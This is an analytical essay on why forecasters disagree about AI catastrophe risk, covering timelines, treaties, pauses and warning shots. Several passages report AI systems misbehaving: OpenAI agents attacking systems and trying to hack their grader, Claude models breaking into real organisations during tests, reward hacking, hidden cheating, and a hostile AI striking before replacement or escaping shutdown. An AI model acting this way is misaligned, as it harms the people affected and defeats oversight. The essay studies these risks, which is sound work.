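Events in 2026 partly test the optimists' view, and at first sight they support it. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thought that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic, and feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Companies did respond, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks.

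But a warning only helps if someone notices it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. That search missed a batch of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

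The number of such cases found in the wider search is reassuring, but the delay in discovering them is less so. Suppose a developer needs seven months to discover a problem. If a new generation of models arrives every year, the developer has five months left to fix the problem before the next one. If a new generation arrives every four months, the next one is already three months old when the developer discovers the problem. The trial-and-error argument can hold under short timelines only if detection gets faster along with everything else.

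#### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers have largely agreed with Anthropic that its models pose little catastrophic risk so far, but their reason is a problem for anyone who expects much more capable models soon.

In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misalignment low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but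 made no redactions.

In the three-factor formula, this verdict concerns arrival much more than misalignment. The models were safe largely because they were not yet powerful enough to be very dangerous. Narayanan expects change to take decades, so he could take some comfort from that for years. On Amodei's timelines, the limits may soon be gone, so he would need evidence that alignment or safeguards work well enough on their own. Jurkovic and colleagues did not think Anthropic had shown that.

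METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Outside evidence indicated that the model could not do this in key fields, though Anthropic's own evidence was not enough to establish the conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the risk was low, this time from the models of mid-July, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Both trends weaken the argument that the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited.

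### Colleagues who are less calm

People with the same information as Amodei, and similar expectations about how fast AI will advance, can be much more alarmed than he is. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios reported that Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

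Hubinger's estimate covers only the next decade, so it implies fairly short timelines. It does not obviously contradict Amodei's, which includes much more than extinction. "Over 10%" is only a lower limit, but if Hubinger's real figure is close to 10%, he too expects humanity to survive. Judging by their estimates, he and Amodei would then hold the same mixed position, though one sounds hopeful and the other frightened.

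They seem to differ more about whether present methods will be enough. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic's approach can show how. Hubinger doesn't think anyone has the method yet. Mowshowitz (2026) describes the crux well in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: Anthropic looks good to people who think the problems are hard but within reach of its approach, and the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. Anthropic's good record on current models is consistent with either possibility, so Amodei and Hubinger can both accept it without coming closer to agreement.

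Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon accused Anthropic of racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab. Believing that one's own project carries little risk can therefore help raise the risk for everyone. People who found or join such companies are especially likely to hold this belief, which is a reason to look for the argument's supporters outside them.

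### Why a risk estimate doesn't settle whether to build

Many people are baffled that someone could put the risk at 25% and keep building AI. A comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives the usual explanation with illustrative numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. If somebody is going to build it anyway, Anthropic would double the risk from 20% to 40% by stopping alone. On those assumptions, someone who thinks the risk is high should still keep going.

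Under some assumptions, even a person with a low p(doom) should stop building AI. If building it now carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and waiting ten years would cut that to 1%, many people would choose to wait. The decision depends on how the risk compares with the risk under each alternative, and on the benefits given up. Amodei puts a lot of weight on those benefits, which he thinks could include cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and on keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

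Coxon's complaint points to a flaw in the 80-versus-60 reasoning. If the heads of three companies each believe their own company is the safe one, all three will race, and at least two are wrong. The reasoning also leaves out the possibility that everyone agrees to slow down. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants governments and companies to limit its pace. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal, and resume only if negotiations failed. Two people who agree on every probability of catastrophe in this section could still disagree about pausing because they judge the chances of a deal differently.

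Amodei has acted on his worries to some extent. On 30 November 2026, he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

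The six-week delay shows that he will accept some commercial cost for safety, though one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. The delay is much shorter than the year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

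## How can someone expect powerful AI late and still think it very dangerous?

Ben expects AGI to come late but to be dangerous. People can easily mistake him for someone who doesn't worry about AI unless they ask him about more than the next few years.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern among people it had recruited as sceptics. In April and May 2023 it ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The project brought together 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were much more worried. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts,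 recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but hardly changed their minds. The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

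The final medians were much closer on some questions than on others:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. "Displacing humans" means that AI has at least as much power relative to us as we had relative to other species in 2023. Some participants might welcome being displaced in this sense.

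### How much of the dispute is about dates?

The concerned group's estimate of the risk by 2100 is 167 times the sceptics', but its estimate over 1,000 years is only a third higher. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about the timing of the danger.

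The two groups agree, at least to the nearest century, about when AI will match people at mental work, but they disagree about what happens next. The concerned participants expect AI to dominate the world by the middle of this century, whereas the sceptics' median forecasts leave at least 350 years between powerful AI and AI dominance. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Sceptics also tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues say they still want to explain the sceptics' long gap.

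Many sceptics found their own risk estimates worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another objected to the label because they considered themselves concerned too.

Dates can't explain the whole difference, though. If we spread the sceptics' 30% evenly over 1,000 years, about 2.3% falls in the 77 years before 2100. Their forecast of existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%, about a nineteenth of that. They may have given the lower figure partly because they expect most of the harm centuries from now, after AI becomes dominant, but the two questions also covered different outcomes.

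An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The 1,000-year question also counted misaligned AI halving the human population, and AI pushing human well-being below 4 out of 10. A sceptic could assign nearly all of their 30% to widespread misery rather than extinction, so the two groups may give similar totals but expect quite different futures.

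Rosenberg and colleagues also name three sources of disagreement besides dates: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. For any of these reasons, the sceptics might still estimate a lower risk even if they accepted the concerned group's dates.

None of the figures in the table is strictly a conditional risk. The 30% includes futures in which AI never displaces us or in which people do the damage by misusing weaker systems. Dividing 0.12% by 90% gives a rough conditional figure for powerful AI, a 0.13% risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it arrives by then. On that definition of arrival, the sceptics think AI will come fairly soon and be very safe for the rest of the century. They resemble Ben only if "arrival" means the point at which AI becomes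 dominant.

The project was also small, and its organisers chose people because they disagreed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts in the institute's earlier, larger tournament put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The concerned group was therefore probably much more worried than the typical expert.

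### Why a later design could be less safe

Some AI safety researchers expect AGI to come late because they doubt that language models, the technology behind systems such as Claude, will lead to it. They think that whatever does lead to it will be harder to control, and therefore dangerous. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, sets out this view in *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*, both published in June 2025.

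Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI. It should be able, for instance, to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks language models will never manage this and that it will take a different learning algorithm, more like the human brain's. He cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists, since people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same basic brain design that their ancestors had on the African savannah.

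#### What imitation does for safety

Byrnes thinks language models are fairly safe because they learn mainly by imitating people. In pretraining, a model reads a passage and predicts what comes next, and each correction makes it more likely to write what the human author wrote. The model therefore learns directly to behave like the people it observes. People who write kindly are rarely preparing to betray the reader, so a model that has picked up the habit of kindness from them probably isn't either.

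Later training rewards good answers, but he argues that this mostly strengthens habits the model already has. In *Foom & Doom 2* he gives a partly invented example in which a model with random settings might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of correctly proving a difficult theorem. Pretraining raises that chance to 0.1%, and the later stages raise it to 30%. Pretraining therefore improves the chance by 47 factors of ten, and everything afterwards improves it by only about two and a half.

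The protection weakens as rewards play a larger part in training. Rewarding a model for pleasant answers removes rude and incoherent behaviour, but a model that is nice only until it gets a chance to misbehave earns the same rewards as one that is reliably nice. Rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks is worse, because lying or cheating sometimes works. Byrnes therefore feels fairly good about language models that are mostly imitators, and less good about those trained heavily with rewards.

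#### What happens without it

A brain-like AI would not learn by imitation in this sense. People do copy each other, but only when they want to, and Byrnes thinks those wants ultimately come from the brain's reward system. He gives the example of watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer without social instincts would learn that queueing gets you ice cream and that nobody minds. They would join the queue if they wanted ice cream, but they would feel no desire to fit in and no sympathy if Ahmed looked sad.

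An AI like this could learn everything about human kindness without wanting to be kind. It would get its goals from its *reward function*, the code that scores what it does. If that code did not make the AI care about people's welfare, Byrnes expects the AI to treat people as one more thing to use or manipulate. It might still behave well while people could switch it off, because behaving well would serve its other goals.

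Punishing bad behaviour is not an easy fix. A reward function based only on the AI's visible behaviour will reward hiding bad behaviour as much as avoiding it. Programs also exploit the literal wording of their rewards. One learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Byrnes says nobody yet knows what reward function would stop a brain-like AGI from trying to kill everyone.

The human brain is also the best evidence that the problem has a solution. If Byrnes is right about how brains learn, most people become reasonably kind through the same process that he fears in machines. He accepts this and suspects that our genes encode compassion in the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, which he is trying to work out. This is one reason he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. Evolution could shape our behaviour only indirectly, by giving us drives that then shaped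 what we learned, whereas programmers could write an AI's drives themselves. Byrnes therefore predicts disaster on the assumption that nobody makes the necessary conceptual breakthrough first.

The argument's weak point is that nobody has built the system it describes. Byrnes infers the system's dangers from a theory of the brain that neuroscientists do not agree on, and from reward-trained programs far simpler than a brain. If engineers could give the new design human-like habits from the start, much of the argument would no longer apply.

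### Would the extra years help?

Late arrival is reassuring only if people use the extra time to prepare for the right thing. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of those working on AI safety and governance assume a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives some other way, twenty years of experience with language models may be of little use.

He also expects the new design to improve very suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that getting from the first clearly impressive version to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, which he contrasts with the millions in *AI 2027*. He thinks this would take two years at most, and possibly almost no time. He thinks the training would need roughly the computing power of a single gaming graphics card, so tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it.

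This would undermine the trial-and-error argument made by optimists such as Amodei, which assumes that each system is only a small step beyond the last. On Byrnes's account, people might learn little from the last system they could safely study, because it would be too weak, and then be unable to contain the next one. Monitoring large data centres would not help governments much either.

A long comment below the essay disputes that powerful AI would arrive so suddenly. The commenter expects the first versions to be inefficient, need huge amounts of computing power and work in combination with language models. The commenter also expects that someone with a large cluster would build a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes uses AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go without human examples, to illustrate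 how AI could quickly overtake people. But the commenter estimates that going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play at Go took 30 to 300 times more computing power, and points out that Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the human range.

Byrnes replied that adding imitation would hold the new design back, but that is a claim about an unknown algorithm. The commenter has some historical support, since Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened years earlier. His case for danger would still hold if the transition were slower, but it would be weaker because people would have more chances to catch a callous AI before it became powerful.

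### How late, and how dangerous?

In 2025, Byrnes said the new design would "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050. That is close to the range of published dates that Growiec and Prettner collected, so his forecast is late only compared with those of people such as Amodei and Kokotajlo. He does not rule out superintelligence by 2030 or a wait of more than 25 years.

He gives no exact figure for the risk, but he calls a p(doom) of about 50% or lower bafflingly over-optimistic, so his own estimate must be well above that. He adds that if AGI were 25 years away, he would still be much more likely to die because of superintelligence than from all other causes combined.

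Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another safety researcher, expects AGI considerably later, giving a median of around 2075 in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He puts the chance of AGI at 3–10% in the first 10 to 15 years and at 40–45% in the 45 or so years after that, but stresses that these numbers are guesses. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that transforms the world as humanity has, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to build powerful technology.

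Benson-Tilsen expects AGI late because he thinks it probably needs several more fundamental ideas comparable to gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. Such ideas come from a small number of original thinkers, and each may depend on the one before. Companies can add computing power far more easily than they can find more such people. He thinks the success of language models should bring the date forward somewhat, but that it also shows many impressive tasks require less general intelligence than people had assumed.

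On the danger he writes, "If AGI comes, everyone dies." Taken literally, this makes his conditional risk 100%, and his overall risk is then simply the chance that AGI arrives:

- by the mid-2030s: 3–10%
- by about 2080: 43–55%

Someone who expects powerful AI late and thinks it very dangerous would estimate a lower risk up to 2035 than most people who worry about AI, but a very high risk up to 2080.

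The literal reading is probably too strong. Benson-Tilsen is describing alignment research today, and he thinks nobody has good reason to expect any current idea to work. He urges people to start projects that would only produce results in 20 or 50 years, including ways to make people more intelligent so that they can solve the problem. That advice would be pointless if he thought AGI would be fatal whenever it came. He must therefore think AGI is less likely to be fatal if it arrives in 2075 than in 2030, although he does not say by how much.

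He thinks alignment is very hard for any AGI, so his argument, unlike Byrnes's, does not require the later system to lack a safety feature that language models had. Both men work on AI safety, a career that would appeal little to someone who thought AGI was distant and harmless, so their combination of views may be rarer elsewhere.

### If language models fail, why expect anything better soon?

Many people expect AGI soon mainly because of the success of language models, so anyone who thinks these models are a dead end seems to lose that reason. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core learning algorithm, if it has one, and impressive chatbots do not show that we are one insight away. On this view, it would be very good news for at least the next decade if language models were a dead end. This objection does not change how dangerous AGI would be if it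 were built, but it lowers the overall risk for any date in the near future.

One reply is that computing power has become cheap for reasons that don't depend on whether language models reach AGI. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime. A training run of that size recently cost around $200,000, and the price may fall to about $30,000 within five years. Researchers can now afford many experiments on the scale of a brain, which may have been the main thing they lacked. The person who made this argument still gave AGI only about a 20% chance within a decade if current progress stalls.

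Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) makes a different reply, based on Lindy's law. This is a rule of thumb that if something has lasted for a certain time, it will probably last about as long again. The transformer, the design behind language models, had gone nine years without a successor of similar importance, so the median wait for one is nine more years. Modern deep learning was sixteen years old, which suggests sixteen more for a breakthrough on that scale. The blog puts the chance of the smaller breakthrough within three years, and of the larger one within five, at 25% each. Both figures fit a simple formula, in which *a* is the number of years since the last breakthrough and *t* is the number of years ahead:

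P(breakthrough within t years) = t / (a + t)

For the transformer this gives 3/12, or 25%, and for deep learning 5/21, or 24%.

The rule relies on a single past gap in each case, and the next big breakthrough may not be the one that AGI requires. If AGI needs two or three breakthroughs, as Benson-Tilsen thinks possible, the wait is longer. Still, the calculation shows that AGI need not be far away even if language models are not enough. Someone who accepts a 25% chance of the crucial discovery within five years no longer expects AGI especially late, which makes their position less distinctive.

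### What changed in 2026

In a 2025 essay, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, to show that a valuable discovery can elude people for a very long time. No one had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem.

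His general point still holds, since mathematicians had by then gone 167 years without a proof. But he had also predicted that language models would help researchers find the next AI design only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. That is harder to believe now that AI can contribute to mathematics at this level. This evidence is indirect, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while finding out whether a new learning algorithm leads to AGI could take many experiments.

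If Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, powerful AI could come earlier than Byrnes expects in two ways. Language models might become AGI themselves, or they might quickly discover the design that Byrnes fears. In the second case, his argument about danger would still apply in full, only sooner. He considered this possibility in *Foom & Doom 1* and was not sure it mattered to him who made the discovery, since the resulting system would be just as dangerous.

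If language models become AGI themselves, his main argument does not apply, because the system would have learned largely from people. He still warns, though less strongly, that reaching superintelligence would take far more training with rewards, which would dilute the influence of human text. Benson-Tilsen's claim that nobody knows how to align AGI would be unaffected.

Progress in mathematics or programming is strong evidence against powerful AI arriving late, but weak evidence of what would happen once it arrived. Evidence on that would have to come from a powerful system that learned without imitation, or from a reward function that reliably produced kindness. Byrnes expects AIs that learn by imitation to behave well, so Claude's mostly good behaviour does not refute him. His theory may be impossible to test properly until somebody builds the new design, and he thinks that could be too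 late.

Byrnes has changed his wording more than his views. In June 2026 he said he regretted describing the limits of language models as a "plateau". He now compares them to chess engines, which get better with every version but will never take over the world. He expects language models to keep improving at some things while always lacking abilities that matter. In a 2026 discussion he still put powerful AI 5 to 25 years away, so his predicted dates had moved about a year later. In August he argued that imitation still accounts for most of what language models can do, but that even a modest amount of reward training had produced obvious misbehaviour, which he considered a bad sign for models trained with more of it.

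The sceptics in the 2023 project may have even less reason to revise their estimates. They already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux for either group. Demonstrations of danger mattered more to the sceptics than theoretical arguments did. One of the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

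## How can someone think alignment is hard and still expect institutions to cope?

Someone who doubts that researchers will learn to align AGI in time can still expect humanity to survive, if they trust governments and companies to hold it back or contain it. In the three-factor formula, this person might put the chance of arrival at 90%, the chance of misalignment at 80% and the chance that the response fails at 10%, for an overall risk of about 7%. The alarmed package has the same first two numbers but an 80% chance that the response fails, which raises the overall risk to about 58%.

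Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on controls other than alignment, come close to this view. But they also expect decades of gradual change, which makes the institutions' job easier. The view is harder to defend for someone who expects AGI within a few years.

### Possible, desirable or likely?

People who sound hopeful about institutions may mean that a good response is possible, that governments should attempt one, or that they probably will. Only the last of these beliefs is a reason to think failure is unlikely. A doctor can tell a heavy smoker that quitting is possible and urgent, and still expect him to keep smoking.

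The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and it has worked out in detail how governments could prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe applications available. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the main terms. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. Signatories would move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly $500,000 of hardware, into monitored facilities. The rules for training would depend on the number of calculations:

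- above 10²²: inspectors from both countries must approve and monitor the run
- above 10²³: no further training of an existing model
- above 10²⁴: no training at all

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ calculations each, starting with GPT-4. The treaty would set the limit at 10²⁴, a tenth of that amount, so companies would be forbidden to train anything like their current products again.

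MIRI argues that governments could accept such terms out of self-interest, because no country benefits from building a machine that nobody can control. But AI is also useful, and each country fears falling behind, so each would need proof that the others were complying. Inspectors can provide some of that proof because very few companies are involved in making advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

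This argument works only if governments believe in the danger. MIRI offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* for governments to use "if they recognized the dangers". It responds to doubts about political will by saying that, for many policies, the will is lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, a near miss, popular pressure or better-informed policymakers could change things quickly. It doesn't say how likely any of these is. It also doesn't expect governments to adopt the full treaty at once, and suggests they begin with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. MIRI argues that a strong response is possible and desirable, but doesn't predict one.

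Whether the treaty would work also depends on what kind of AI turns out to be dangerous. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could train a brain-like AGI, far below the 16-chip threshold. MIRI partly allows for this by also restricting research into more efficient training methods, but inspectors would find that research much harder to monitor than chips.

Yoshua Bengio also sounds more hopeful than he used to, but about the technical problem. He said in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*), because he believes developers can train an AI to judge what is probably true without giving it goals of its own. In April he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he now thinks people are more likely to use AI to seize power than to lose control of it by accident, partly because he sees a way to prevent such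 an accident. He wants treaties to address the remaining risks.

Bengio is optimistic about alignment and worried about institutions, which is the reverse of the position here. He believes governments "can move very quickly" once they understand a big risk, and cites the agreements on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer (Hampson profiles him in *Yoshua Bengio*), but he is describing what they are capable of. The 2023 open letter he signed asked AI companies to pause for at least six months, and they did not.

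### Why danger might bring its own response

In June 2025, Lex Fridman asked Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, for his p(doom). Pichai gave no number, but called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and said he was optimistic anyway. He predicted that if p(doom) really is high, all of humanity will at some point want to bring it down, so the risk has a "self-modulating aspect" (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He didn't say that alignment in particular is hard, but he comes closer than MIRI or Bengio to the view that alignment is hard and institutions will cope.

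On Pichai's view, danger and response depend on each other. A toy formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that when the danger is *d*, the chance that the response fails is 1 − *d*, so that people try harder the worse things look:

overall risk = d × (1 − d)

A danger of 10% then gives an overall risk of 9%, and so does a danger of 90%. The overall risk is highest, at 25%, when the danger is 50%, because that is serious enough to do great harm but not serious enough to get everyone to cooperate. Nobody knows the real relationship, but if it is anything like this, someone can think alignment is very hard and still think the overall risk is low.

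The dependence can also run the other way. In the earlier example of 100 futures, a rushed race left the response too weak in 40 of the 50 with misaligned AI. If Pichai is right, the figure might be 10 of the 50:

- Danger and weak response tend to coincide: 50% × 80% = 40%
- Neither affects the other: 50% × 50% = 25%
- Danger provokes a strong response: 50% × 20% = 10%

A race and a public backlash could both happen, so the dispute is about which would have more effect on governments.

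#### People can only respond to what they see

Pichai's mechanism requires the danger to be visible while there is still time to act. Suppose misalignment is 80% likely, and the response fails 20% of the time if people see the danger early enough but 95% of the time if they don't. These are invented numbers, but they show how much depends on visibility:

| Chance that people see the danger in time | Chance that the response fails | Risk, given AGI |
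|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.5% | 22% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 46% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 70% |

The same person, with the same faith in governments, could end up anywhere between 22% and 70%.

This is a particular problem for anyone who thinks alignment is hard, because AI that hides its faults is one of the things that would make it hard. If training only teaches a coding agent to conceal its cheating, developers see fewer warning signs as the problem gets worse. Pichai's argument is much stronger if systems instead keep misbehaving openly whatever developers try.

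Even a visible danger may not be enough to make countries cooperate. Pichai himself said that it is very tough to organise all of humanity the way one can organise a company. Axios reports that when the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance whether the government could intervene to stop an out-of-control AI, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause if the United States did. Two governments can both fear AI and still keep developing it because each fears the other more.

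The argument can also undermine itself. If company heads and ministers expect everyone to rally later, they have less reason to do anything now.

### Will there be a warning shot?

Many people who expect institutions to act late but successfully are counting on a warning shot. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines a warning shot as an AI-related disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as 9/11 frightened them about terrorism. He gives a 50% chance of one before the "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

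He expects one because AI systems fail in strange and badly coordinated ways. Their capabilities are improving faster than their stupid mistakes are disappearing, so a company may put a system in charge of something important when it can plan a disaster but isn't yet clever enough to wait. Even a rational AI with hostile aims might act early, because its developers will probably replace it within a year or so and a small chance of success is better than none.

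On the other hand, people may give AI control of dangerous systems slowly and fix faults as they go, which would leave an erratic AI few opportunities to do damage. A superintelligence might emerge inside a laboratory first and be smart enough to wait before acting. If the failures stay small, such as a self-driving car crash, companies and journalists can dismiss them as ordinary bugs.

The arguments for expecting a warning shot mostly assume an AI that is clumsy or in a hurry. A patient, deceptive AI would give less warning and would also be the hardest to align. The chance of a warning shot could therefore be much lower than the 50% average in the futures where people most need one.

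The size of the shock matters too. Bengio told Hampson that he hopes for a "Goldilocks accident", large enough to wake people up but too small to do serious damage to infrastructure or institutions. He fears that the danger will instead grow so gradually that people get used to it. He thought Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking into software, was already having some effect, because it had alarmed national security agencies in several countries, including the United States and China.

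In September 2026, Coxon's resignation post alarmed the public without any disaster having occurred. Axios reported that p(doom) had suddenly become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people. This supports Pichai's view, since fear can spread before anyone gets hurt. But a real incident can't serve as a warning if nobody knows about it, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of Claude's break-ins.

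People may also respond to the wrong problem. After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Better defences will help against hackers, and perhaps against some rogue AI systems, but they won't help anyone align AI.

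### Why a 40% chance of a pause barely changes Alexander's estimate

Alexander puts p(doom) at 20%. He also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He mainly means a slowdown in which each country monitors the other's data centres and both limit training to a pace that lets researchers test every generation of models thoroughly. He thinks it could provide 20 to 50 more years.

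The 40% relies heavily on future events. If the US government decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, Alexander thinks the talks would have only a 15% chance of success. The 40% is higher even though it also covers the possibility that the United States never asks. For the two estimates to fit together, the talks must become much more promising by the time they happen. If the United States has a 60% chance of seeking a pause, for instance, the talks must then succeed two times out of three:

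60% × 67% ≈ 40%

Even if the United States were certain to ask, the talks would need a 40% chance of success. Alexander expects the improvement to come from a warning shot, a growing sense that AI is becoming too powerful too quickly, or a US government more willing to negotiate.

He had settled on his 20% before he thought a pause was realistic. It might seem that he should now lower it to 12%, by counting the 20% risk only in the 60% of futures without a pause:

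60% × 20% + 40% × 0% = 12%

Alexander rejects this calculation for two reasons.

#### Pauses are likelier where they are needed less

Slower progress and more warning shots would make a pause more likely, and would also make it more likely that alignment succeeds without one. To see the effect, imagine 100 futures and split them into a safer half and a more dangerous half. The numbers are made up, but they match Alexander's totals of 20% and 40%:

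| | Safer half | More dangerous half |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if there is no pause | 10% | 30% |
| Futures with a pause | 30 | 10 |
| Futures without a pause | 20 | 40 |

Suppose for now that a pause removes all the risk. Catastrophe then occurs in 2 of the 20 unpaused futures in the safer half and 12 of the 40 in the more dangerous half, for a total of 14 out of 100, not 12. That is 14 of the 60 futures without a pause, or 23%, which fits Alexander's guess that his real figure for no pause is a few points above 20%.

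#### A pause mostly postpones the danger

The larger correction drops the assumption that a pause removes all the risk. Alexander thinks a pause would help alignment research a little, but would mainly postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries. If a pause only halves the risk, three more of the 100 futures end in catastrophe, and the total rises from 14% to 17%. He suspects his own figure is about 18%, but rounds it to 20% because people object to such precise estimates. He admits he may also be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

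His second reason applies only to a p(doom) without a cutoff date. A 30-year pause that began in 2030 would remove nearly all the risk of catastrophe by 2050 in the futures where it happened. Most people alive today would also care a great deal about a 30-year delay, even if it left the eventual risk unchanged.

Alexander also considers the dangers of a pause. He guesses that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons, and 5% through some kind of social decline. Humanity would face at least some of that danger without a pause too. He still favours a pause, partly because it might not last 30 years, and he considers a five-year pause an easy choice.

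#### Does Alexander hold this position?

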